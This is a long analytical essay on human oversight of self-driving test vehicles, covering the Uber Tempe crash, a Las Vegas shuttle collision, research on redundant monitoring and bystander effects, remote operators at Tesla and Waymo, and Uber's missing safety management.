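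Volvo later simulated how its own system, City Safety, would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system detected her on a collision path at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations, slowing the car gave her enough time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

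Volvo was modelling its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally, that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and that the driver did nothing. The real car was travelling between 43 and 44 mph 1.4 seconds before impact, slightly above the top speed at which City Safety was supposed to handle pedestrians.

Two outside tests give the simulation some support. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. It therefore seems safe to estimate that Volvo's system would at least have greatly reduced the speed of the crash. The NTSB likewise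 concluded that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The warning might have helped even without the automatic braking. The safety driver was still looking down 2.5 seconds before impact. A warning then would have given her about 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake hard enough to stop. That is very little time for a distracted person, but more than she had when she looked up on her own.

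Volvo's system was designed to back up a human driver, so it warned the driver first and intervened if the driver did not respond. Uber instead relied on the safety driver to back up its automated driving system (ADS), which alerted her only after it was too late to act usefully. The NTSB concluded that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have achieved

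A rough calculation shows how much each of Uber's braking limits mattered. It is simplified arithmetic based on the speeds in the investigators' data, and the NTSB did not publish it. Those speeds imply that the car travelled about 22.3 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. Under steady braking,

v² = u² − 2ad

where v is the speed at impact, u is the speed when braking begins, a is the deceleration and d is the distance to the point of impact. With u at 19.3 metres per second (43.2 mph), a at 7 m/s² and d at 22.3 metres, v comes to about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

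| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the slowing that took place | 39 mph |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | About 35 mph |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³, Uber's later limit, to a maximum of 7 m/s² | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once, the average that police found the car could achieve there | Stops just short of Herzberg |

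The figures for immediate braking are slightly optimistic, because brakes need a fraction of a second to build pressure. The 35 mph figure also doesn't account for the vehicle already slowing gently for the turn. If braking had built up from that slowing, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph.

The calculation also assumes that Herzberg would have been in the same place when the car arrived. With 7 m/s² of braking, the car would have taken nearly half a second longer to reach her, and at an ordinary walking pace she would have moved about 0.6 metres further. The car struck her slightly to the right of its centre, and she was walking towards that side, so she might have come close to clearing it.

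Removing any one of Uber's emergency rules would have achieved little. Without action suppression, the ADS would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent, though the alert would have come a second earlier. If Uber had allowed braking to soften a collision but kept suppression, the ADS could not have braked until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would then have reduced the speed only to about 37 mph. Letting the braking force build up faster would have made no difference while suppression prevented braking.

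An engineer who designed any one of these rules could therefore truthfully say that changing it alone would hardly have altered the crash. This is a small version of the problem of many hands, because the rules caused the harm in combination and a review of each one separately could miss that.

### The time an attentive driver had

The NTSB's estimate that an attentive driver had two to four seconds depends partly on the shape of the road. When the ADS first detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away. From there, a driver watching the road would normally have had Herzberg in view.

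Police tests showed that the car could stop from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the driver had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact. This understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to reach a given point than one that keeps its speed. A calculation based on stopping distance gives the driver roughly 2.6 and 4.3 seconds.

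Investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than the car's video, in which Herzberg became visible only about two seconds before impact. An attentive driver might therefore have seen her earlier than that. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer's task was easier than the safety driver's, since the car was moving at only 5 mph and the officer presumably knew where to look.

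A driver who was watching could therefore have prevented the crash. The ADS recognised the emergency so late that, within Uber's limits, it could only have made the crash less severe. This supports Uber's view that a person was the better protection in such a case, but only if that person was paying attention, and this driver was looking down. Automatic braking at 1.2 seconds could have worked whether or not she was watching.

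### The case for restraining the brakes

Uber's choices were less reckless than they seem from a list of disabled safeguards. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in a test system, because such a system is expected to raise false alarms and make other errors.

False alarms are dangerous too. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out that a car that often brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, because people follow too closely. Uber's record lends this some support, since another vehicle ran into the back of the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. The NTSB does not specify how many of those followed hard braking by the ADS, so we can't tell from this figure how much suppression helped.

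Hard braking could also harm the people on board. Business Insider described a safety driver so sick from the car's braking that he sat with his head between his knees, trying not to vomit. Others complained of headaches. After the manager responsible for safety rode in the car himself, he took drivers off the route until engineers had fixed the problem.

That episode also shows that when a car braked too much, Uber could instead stop testing on a route until the fault was fixed. The commentary on Uber's "smoother ride" suggests a technical alternative, in which the software would require more certainty before braking hard when someone is close behind and brake more readily when the road behind is clear. This would have reduced the risk of rear-end crashes without withholding the brakes in every emergency.

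A year before the crash, the programme depended heavily on its drivers. In one week in March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on one Tempe loop, according to CityLab (2018), and two miles between what the company called bad experiences. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that one week's figures are a poor measure of progress. He also thought drivers were regularly stepping in out of caution, even when no accident was imminent.

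These figures help explain why engineers might have seen the driver as a dependable part of the system, since people who take over every mile or so are clearly paying attention. But an intervention rate from 2017 is weak evidence of how closely drivers were watching in 2018, especially if the software had improved.

The strongest evidence against Uber's defence is that, after the crash, engineers overcame the technical obstacles, though these were real. When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking on while its own automated driving system was driving. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's. The two companies had also agreed which system's braking command would take priority in different circumstances.

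Uber shortened the suppression period in stages, checking the effects, and then removed it. The new software braked in an emergency even if braking could only make the impact less severe, and it could increase braking force four times as fast as before. It kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock.

Uber told investigators that these changes had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was testing only at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is limited evidence that the same software could have run safely at 45 mph in Tempe. Uber could also have tested at lower speeds before the crash, though it would have learned less about faster roads.

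Uber also ran the Tempe sensor data through software from September 2018. In that simulation, the ADS recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The result depends on Uber's own model, and the new software included other improvements, some of which Uber had planned before the crash, so the simulation cannot show which change would have saved her. It suggests that recognising her earlier would have helped far more than braking harder at the end, because the car would have had time to slow normally.

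The defence that a test system is expected to fail also depends on other protections working when it does. Uber weakened several of these over the same period by switching off Volvo's system, limiting its own system's braking and removing the second crew member, so more depended on one driver's attention.

### The controller in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017, four months before the Tempe crash, a reversing truck hit a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. That test also relied on a person, who was paying attention but did not have the controls within easy reach. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), nobody was hurt and both vehicles remained in service.

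The French company Navya built the shuttle, and Keolis, a public transport company, operated it. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. An attendant rode with the passengers to supervise and could drive it with a hand-held controller, which also worked the horn. Keolis kept the controller in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin.

The shuttle's sensors detected the truck 45 metres away and tracked it continuously. Engineers had programmed the shuttle to stop three metres from any obstacle in its path. The shuttle had nearly stopped when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it.

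The attendant told investigators that he had considered moving the shuttle manually but had very little time. He added that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis's policy. Yet when Keolis asked NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, for permission to import the shuttle, it said that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual use and that a trained driver would always be in a position to take control if needed. NHTSA could therefore believe that a person would be able to step in during an emergency like this, but Keolis's policy did not allow for that.

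Navya's control centre in France could watch the shuttle through its cameras, but could not safely drive it because of network delay. Only the attendant could realistically move it. The software had stopped the shuttle as intended, but it depended on a person to steer the shuttle off its mapped path and round an obstacle.

The truck driver was relying on the shuttle too. He had seen it approaching and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The NTSB named his reversing and this assumption as the probable cause, and the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor.

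It is unclear whether a controller within reach would have prevented the collision. The attendant would have had eleven seconds to switch to manual mode, check that the road behind was clear and move the shuttle. Sounding the horn would have been quicker, and the NTSB thought it could have worked better than waving to get the truck driver's attention. After the collision, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

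## What happens when two people share the watching

Uber's test cars in Tempe carried two employees each until the autumn of 2017. A second person may compensate for a driver's inattention less than expected, because experiments since the 1960s suggest that people often watch less carefully when someone else is watching too.

### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, wanted to explain why witnesses sometimes do nothing, starting from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times had reported that at least 38 people watched the attack without intervening. Barleben and O'Mahony, in the textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*, write more cautiously that neighbours "were thought to have heard" her cries, but the experiment does not depend on which version is right.

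Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

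| Other listeners the student believed were present | Students | Reported it before the victim's voice cut out | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané suggested several reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present. Nobody in particular has the duty to help or takes the blame for failing to, and someone else may already have acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

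Students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that this made no difference to what they did, although the response rates suggest it did. An engineer who sincerely denies having relied on the safety driver might also be wrong.

The victim's prospects were better than the individual rates suggest, since more listeners also meant more people who might help. Darley and Latané used the formula

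chance that at least one person helps = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

where n is the number of listeners and P is the chance that any one of them helps by a given time. Applied to the percentages in the table, it gives the victim an 85 percent chance of help with one listener, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five. The extra people almost exactly made up for each person's reluctance.

The additional listeners did not make up for the delay. By 45 seconds into the seizure, about half of lone listeners had helped, but nobody in the largest group had. A seizure victim may survive that delay, but an attentive safety driver in Tempe would have had only a few seconds to react.

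These students were strangers facing a single emergency that nobody had assigned them to handle. Safety drivers are paid to watch, so research on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone, is closer to their situation. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) cites a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, which found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when they expect their partner to do well and when their own work duplicates their partner's. All of these conditions can apply to two people watching the same reliable car.

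### Two people checking one machine

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested whether a second crew member catches an automated aid's errors. In a simulated flight, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always correct, so anyone who checked them could have caught every error.

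On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person did not significantly change either figure. Warning students beforehand about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but did not reduce missed events. A journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both errors.

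This is weaker evidence of loafing than it first appears. To imitate a co-pilot's other duties, Skitka gave the second student in each pair 75 multiplication problems to work through during the flight. These students may have missed events because they were busy with the problems. The experiment also did not measure how often each person checked the instruments.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether people check an automated system less when they believe a partner is checking it too. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, during which an automated system made 144 diagnoses. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening the raw data behind it. Those who worked alone fully checked about 112 diagnoses on average, compared with about 85 for those who believed a partner was checking the same ones. The gap widened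 during the session because people working alone checked slightly more over time, while the others checked slightly less.

Between them, the two partners checked 125 diagnoses, compared with 112 for one person, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from having a second person.

The averages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that pairs fell short of what two people could have covered because each partner checked fewer diagnoses, not because both neglected the same ones. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would have covered about 137 between them. Two who each checked 85 would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did.

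Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) then tested a remedy. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to count found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. In other pairs, each person expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people checked more when they expected someone to track their individual performance.

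A company could apply this cheaply by telling drivers that it will review each person's watching and then doing so. Uber's drivers would have had little reason to expect a review if they knew how rarely supervisors watched the cabin videos. The effect may wear off. These experiments lasted a single session, and in Google's motorway trial at least one person stopped watching despite a warning about the cameras.

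### When the partner is a robot

Even a lone safety driver shares the watching with the ADS. In the 2023 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects in red. All the defects in the first 240 pictures were marked, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 were not.

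People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3, even though both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each picture and spent similar amounts of time searching. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. Victor and colleagues had found much the same on a test track, where drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. A supervisor who checked only where these people looked would not have noticed the problem.

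The result needs repeating with more people, because the reported test statistic falls short of the usual threshold for significance if the test allows for a difference in either direction. The rarity of defects could also explain the result, since rare signals are harder to catch even when nobody is loafing. People working alone found defects throughout the session, while the robot's partners went about an hour without meeting one that the robot had missed.

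For a company testing cars, the distinction may make little difference to the size of the risk, because a good ADS is both a reliable partner and a source of rare errors. But it does affect the remedy, since individual feedback might reduce loafing but would not make errors more frequent. Staging errors on a test track could help with their rarity.

### The arithmetic of two watchers

Engineers often duplicate a part so that the system still works if one fails. If each of two parts fails 1 time in 10, and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 100. Two people may fail together more often than this calculation predicts, because knowing about a partner may make each of them less careful and may also make them careless at the same moments.

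For two people,

chance that both miss = chance that one misses × chance that the other misses too

where the last figure counts only the hazards that the first person has missed. The table uses invented numbers.

| Who is watching | Each person misses | Nobody sees |
|---|---|---|
| One careful person | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Two people, as careful as if alone, with unrelated misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
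| Two people who relax, with unrelated misses | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Two people who relax and miss the same hazards | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

If one careful person misses 10 hazards in 100, two such people whose misses are unrelated should together miss only 1. If sharing the watching makes each of them twice as likely to miss a hazard, the pair misses 4, so adding the second person cuts misses by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. Each would have to miss almost 1 hazard in 3 before the pair did worse than one careful person alone.

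Two people watching the road can miss more hazards than one careful person if they tend to miss the same ones. For example, two people might each miss 1 hazard in 5, while a careful person working alone misses 1 in 10. The pair does worse if the second person misses more than half of the hazards the first has missed. This could happen in a test car because both people look into the same dark stretch of road, and both have come to expect, after the same uneventful trips, that nobody will step out there.

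Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which sharing the work reduces each person's reliability by about 15 percent. A crew of two or three was still more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually became less reliable.

The table counts a hazard as caught if either person sees it, but in Uber's cars the person in the passenger seat could not brake and had to warn the driver, which took time. The second person therefore helped more with slow problems, such as a car drifting towards the wrong lane, than with a pedestrian a few seconds away.

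### Uber's second seat

During September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. After the Tempe crash, a company spokesman told the New York Times that the second employee had been there only for data-related tasks, not for safety. The NTSB described a broader job that included watching the car's path, and found that removing the second employee took away a layer of protection.

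None of these experiments showed pairs doing worse than people working alone, so they give no reason to think that removing someone makes a test safer. A manager could still use them to defend Uber's change by arguing that if pairs catch no more errors than one person does, the second salary adds no safety. But the change also gave the remaining driver a task that had belonged to the second person, logging events on a tablet.

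The laboratory pairs also differed from a crew in a car, who can see each other. Cymek and colleagues put dividers between their participants and told them not to talk, so participants couldn't see whether their partners were working. A colleague beside the safety driver in Tempe would have had many chances to object to her looking down before Elaine Herzberg came into view.

Being visible to a colleague may work like the individual feedback in Cymek's 2018 experiment, because both make each person's effort easy to identify. But the colleague might stay silent out of friendship, or might be looking at a phone too.

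The second crew member's separate duties could also have reduced loafing, because people loaf more when their work duplicates a partner's. Suppose one employee drives and the other calls out every pedestrian near the road. The driver would notice if the calls stopped, and neither could assume that the other was doing both jobs. But Skitka's co-pilots also had a separate task, and their crews did no better than people working alone. The co-pilots' task was to do sums, which had nothing to do with the flight and drew their attention away from it.

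A separate task is therefore most likely to help if the person has to watch the road to do it. Uber's second crew member had to call out road signs, which kept their eyes on the street, but also had to log events, which took their eyes off it. Uber could have kept the first task in the car and moved as much of the logging as possible to an office.

It is harder to judge whether a second person would have saved Herzberg. A passenger who saw her in the final seconds would have had to shout, and the driver would then have had to look up, understand the warning and brake, which would have used most of the time available. The second person would probably have done more good by getting the driver to put the phone away half an hour earlier.

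Uber's earlier crash record doesn't show whether a second employee made testing safer, because it covers periods with one employee per car and periods with two, and most of the crashes were other vehicles hitting the test cars. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it again put two employees in each car.

### Tesla's monitors and teleoperators

In Tempe, both crew members would have been in the same car. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it divided the work between a safety monitor on board, who could stop the car or call for help, and a teleoperator, who could drive it remotely.

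This arrangement led to two crashes whose details became public only when Tesla released its crash narratives in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, a car stopped at the side of a street in July 2025 and would not go on. The safety monitor asked for support, and a teleoperator took control and drove the car left, up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries.

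In January 2026, a safety monitor in another stationary car asked for help with navigation. A teleoperator took over and drove straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front of the car. Neither car had a passenger.

Tesla limits remote driving to under 10 mph, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), and both crashes happened within that limit. The limit probably made the crashes less severe but did not prevent them. The next table shows who could have stopped the car at each stage and what Tesla's published accounts leave out.

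| Stage | Who was driving | Who could stop the car | What the accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stands still | ADS | ADS or safety monitor | Why the ADS could not continue |
| The monitor asks for help | ADS, still stationary | ADS or safety monitor | What the monitor told the teleoperator about the surroundings |
| The teleoperator sets off | Teleoperator | Teleoperator, and the monitor if the car still obeyed the monitor's controls | Whether the ADS could still brake for an obstacle |
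| The car nears the object | Teleoperator | The same people | Whether either of them saw it or tried to brake |

Reports differ even on where the monitor sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, within reach of the brake pedal. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* places monitors in the passenger seat, where they would have needed another way to stop the car.

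Lack of time was probably less of an obstacle than in Tempe. At 8 or 9 mph, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road needs about six or seven metres to stop. A monitor with a working brake who noticed the fence or barricade from two car lengths away could have prevented the crash. A teleoperator with a clear picture could have too, although network delay would have lengthened the stopping distance.

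Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible explanation, since the monitor and the teleoperator may each rely on the other to step in. A monitor who has just handed a problem to a specialist has reason to expect the specialist to solve it. The teleoperator, who sees the street only through cameras, might expect the monitor in the car to stop it if anything is in the way.

But the same crashes could have happened without either person relying on the other. The monitor may have braked too late or had no way to override the teleoperator. The cameras may not have shown the object. Tesla may never have told monitors to watch for obstacles during remote driving, in which case assigning them that duty would be a simpler remedy than trying to change their expectations. Tesla's internal instructions and the vehicles' control logs would help to distinguish these cases.

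A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a car that had stopped on a dead-end street. As a remote operator tried to get it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. In its crash report to the federal regulator, Tesla listed the driver as remote for the first time.

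Crash reports leave out remote interventions that go well, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision does not show how risky remote driving is. Measuring that risk would require knowing how often teleoperators take over, which Tesla does not disclose. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervened, most withheld the figures, according to TechDefused.

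### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo gives its remote staff less control. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, quoted by Electrek, the company wrote that it had not used remote driving. When a car needs help, a remote assistant offers guidance, which the automated driving system can accept or reject. The system continues to steer and brake.

This avoids the change of drivers that came before both Austin crashes. A teleoperator who overlooks a barricade can drive into it, but if a remote assistant overlooks one and gives bad advice, the ADS may still detect it. Network delay also matters less if nobody is steering over the connection. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, which makes delay relevant to Waymo.

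Waymo has made one exception, which lets specially trained staff in the United States prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. The company told Markey that nobody had used this function outside training. Tesla's operator in Houston was attempting something similar, but with more freedom to steer.

Bad advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. TechDefused describes a case from Markey's report in which a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect input. The ADS could have rejected the advice, but this check only works if the ADS can recognise the mistake. A car is most likely to request help when it cannot interpret a scene, and that is also when it is least able to tell good advice from bad.

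## How the test programme ran without anyone in sole charge of risk

Managers decide how many people ride in a test car, how often anyone checks on them and which streets the car uses. At Uber, the Advanced Technologies Group made those decisions. The group started in 2015 with 40 employees and had more than 1,000 when one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, but no employee had the sole job of judging whether the road tests were safe enough.

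### A thousand employees and no safety department

The division worked from five cities. Engineers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco did most of the core development, while the Tempe site ran road tests. Its 254 safety drivers worked in ten teams, which drove the 40 cars in overlapping shifts from 5 a.m. to 3:30 the next morning. A site manager and 16 supervisors oversaw them.

A safety manager usually briefs staff, assesses operational risks and looks after the organisation's safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that shape how people treat risk. At Uber, even an experienced head of operations would have had a conflict of interest if given these duties, because the same person would have been responsible for getting the cars onto the road and for deciding when testing should stop.

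The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no document setting out which departments and employees had to assess which risks. The parent company had a safety team, but it dealt with ride-hailing. The division also had a System Safety team, which worked on technical matters. The NTSB's operations report mentions this team without describing its work, so it is unclear whether its engineers ever considered how safety drivers behaved.

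Uber acknowledged having no formal safety plan but has argued that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together amounted to one. The argument has some merit, since a safety plan would include the company's hiring standards, three weeks of training, limits on driving hours, and bans on phones and drugs. But a plan should also make someone responsible for hazards that no single policy covers, and Uber's policies and practices did not do this.

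Employees had a list of company values for general guidance, including "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets". An engineer deciding whether to hold back a software update could have found support in them for either choice.

According to the operations report, the safety drivers' team was responsible for adapting to software upgrades and making sure the cars performed safely. That is a very broad duty for hourly workers with no say over the software or the staffing of the cars. After the crash, outside reviewers advised managers to check that every post had a complete, up-to-date job description. Some posts presumably lacked one, although the NTSB does not identify them.

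### Enforcing the phone ban

Uber's policy was that "no driver shall use a hand-held mobile device while driving a test vehicle". Trainers covered it in a driver's first week, and it appeared on posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe. The safety driver in the crash had signed a general agreement to follow company rules, but Uber did not ask drivers to sign the phone ban separately.

To enforce a rule like this, somebody has to look for violations, record the checks and act on what they find. Uber told investigators that managers checked cabin video at random, but also that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Managers recorded a check only when they found a violation. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not supply logs showing when phone checks took place.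 Without such records, an executive could not find out whether anyone had checked on a particular driver in a given month.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Its disciplinary policy required dismissal for any physical use of a phone while operating a test car, but its phone policy called only for discipline "up to and including termination", so the company's rules supported both outcomes.

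The figure of 18 drivers does not show how common phone use was. If all 18 worked in Tempe, they made up 7 percent of the drivers there, but nobody knows how many drivers the managers checked. The figure also cannot be scaled up to the whole workforce, because checks that follow a complaint find more violations than random checks would.

Complaints had to come from the drivers themselves or from their colleagues. Once Uber put a single person in each car, no colleague was there to see a driver using a phone, and enforcement of the phone ban depended almost entirely on video that supervisors rarely watched.

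Each supervisor had about 16 drivers, so watching ten minutes of video of each driver every week would have taken only about two hours and forty minutes. On the night of the crash, the safety driver spent about a third of the time looking down. If her earlier shifts were similar, a single ten-minute clip would probably have shown it. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed video of her. The company still gave her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, when she began driving alone. It judged drivers on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

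Uber dealt with fatigue in a similar way. In February 2018, supervisors received an email reminding them that tired drivers could go home without penalty. The policy was sensible, but it relied on drivers to notice and report their own fatigue.

The drug policy was just as strict on paper, requiring tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. In practice, sites applied it differently, and nobody who joined after May 2017 took a test before starting. The safety driver joined in June and never took one. Her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked her for a test. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber admitted it had never carried out drug checks, which conflicts with the NTSB's account of tests on earlier recruits.

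Drugs apparently did not cause the crash. A police specialist who examined the driver at the scene saw no reason to test her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment. But the missing drug test is better evidence of weak enforcement than the missing video checks, because a busy supervisor can keep putting off a random check, whereas after a fatal crash it is obvious that the test required by the policy is due.

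### A pedestrian crossing midblock

Several departments knew something about the hazard that killed Herzberg. The instructors taught safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, tested them in writing and at the wheel, and then relied on them to stay alert during months of real shifts. The instructors had no control over how the car would respond.

The engineers, too, relied on the driver. Their software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing midblock. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, the system "relies on an attentive operator to intervene" when it fails to perform properly during testing.

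Operations managers briefed drivers daily on software changes and depended on them to report problems. A driver could use the tablet to mark an outside event, an odd action by the ADS or an equipment fault. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that the driver could record whether the situation had been hazardous.

Some midblock crossings may therefore have been recorded in Uber's data, and an analyst could have counted them. The NTSB does not mention anyone doing so. The count would have been too low, since drivers had little reason to mark a pedestrian who crossed well ahead of the car.

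Supervisors met drivers for 10 or 15 minutes at the end of each shift, so they had regular chances to hear about jaywalkers. Managers also knew that some drivers used phones. Together, these facts pointed to a serious gap, because a driver looking at a phone cannot protect a pedestrian whose path the software cannot predict. But supervisors were responsible for drivers' conduct, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that anyone told them which hazards the software left to the driver.

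The safety driver routinely met jaywalkers, so she knew about the hazard too. She told investigators that "sometimes the vehicle would swerve towards a bicycle", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*. Even so, she looked away for seconds at a time, either because she trusted the car enough or because she worried too little about it.

One person with access to all these departments could have identified the problem without new research, then asked for lower speeds, a second crew member or regular video reviews until the software improved. The NTSB concluded that Uber did not adequately manage a risk it should have anticipated.

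### Missing duties and mistaken beliefs

The NTSB's findings show that, without a safety plan, nobody at Uber had a written duty to compare the hazards on a route with the limits of the software and the behaviour of the drivers.

It is much less certain that each group neglected the hazard because it expected another group to deal with it. The table lists that explanation alongside others that fit the same facts.

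| Group | What it did | What it may have believed | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | Taught drivers to look for jaywalkers | Drivers will catch what the car misses | Jaywalkers are a normal part of any driving course |
| Engineers | Built the emergency response around an attentive driver | The driver will step in | They had not yet solved the problem |
| Operations managers | Ran the cars at up to 45 mph with one person on board | Engineers have made the software fit for the route | They knew its limits and accepted the risk |
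| Supervisors | Rarely reviewed cabin video | Drivers are watching the road | They were busy, and nobody set a number of checks |
| Safety driver | Looked down repeatedly | The car will cope | She was bored or careless, whatever she thought of the car |

The evidence is strongest for the engineers, because Uber explained its emergency braking rules. For the safety driver, it comes from video of her eyes and research on complacency. For the managers, it consists mostly of omissions, which can have many causes. A supervisor might skip video reviews because of paperwork rather than trust in the drivers.

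Uber could also act on a hazard without a safety department, as it did when harsh braking made drivers ill, but that harm was obvious to anyone in the car. A car that misjudged pedestrians, with a driver who looked at a phone, could go round the loop for months without hurting anyone, so someone had to look for the danger.

### Robbie Miller's email

At least one manager did look for risks. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving division, Eric Meyhofer, and its vice-president for software, Jon Thomason. Gizmodo Australia reports that it also went to five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December. Most accounts describe Miller as a manager in testing operations, though Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, calls him head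 of self-driving truck operations.

Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", usually because the driver or the technology behaved poorly. He added that several drivers seemed to lack proper vetting or training and that drivers rarely lost their jobs over repeated infractions, according to Corbett (2018) in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reports that he also complained of near misses that nobody had properly investigated. He wanted the division to build "a culture rooted in safety". His most concrete proposal was to put a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*.

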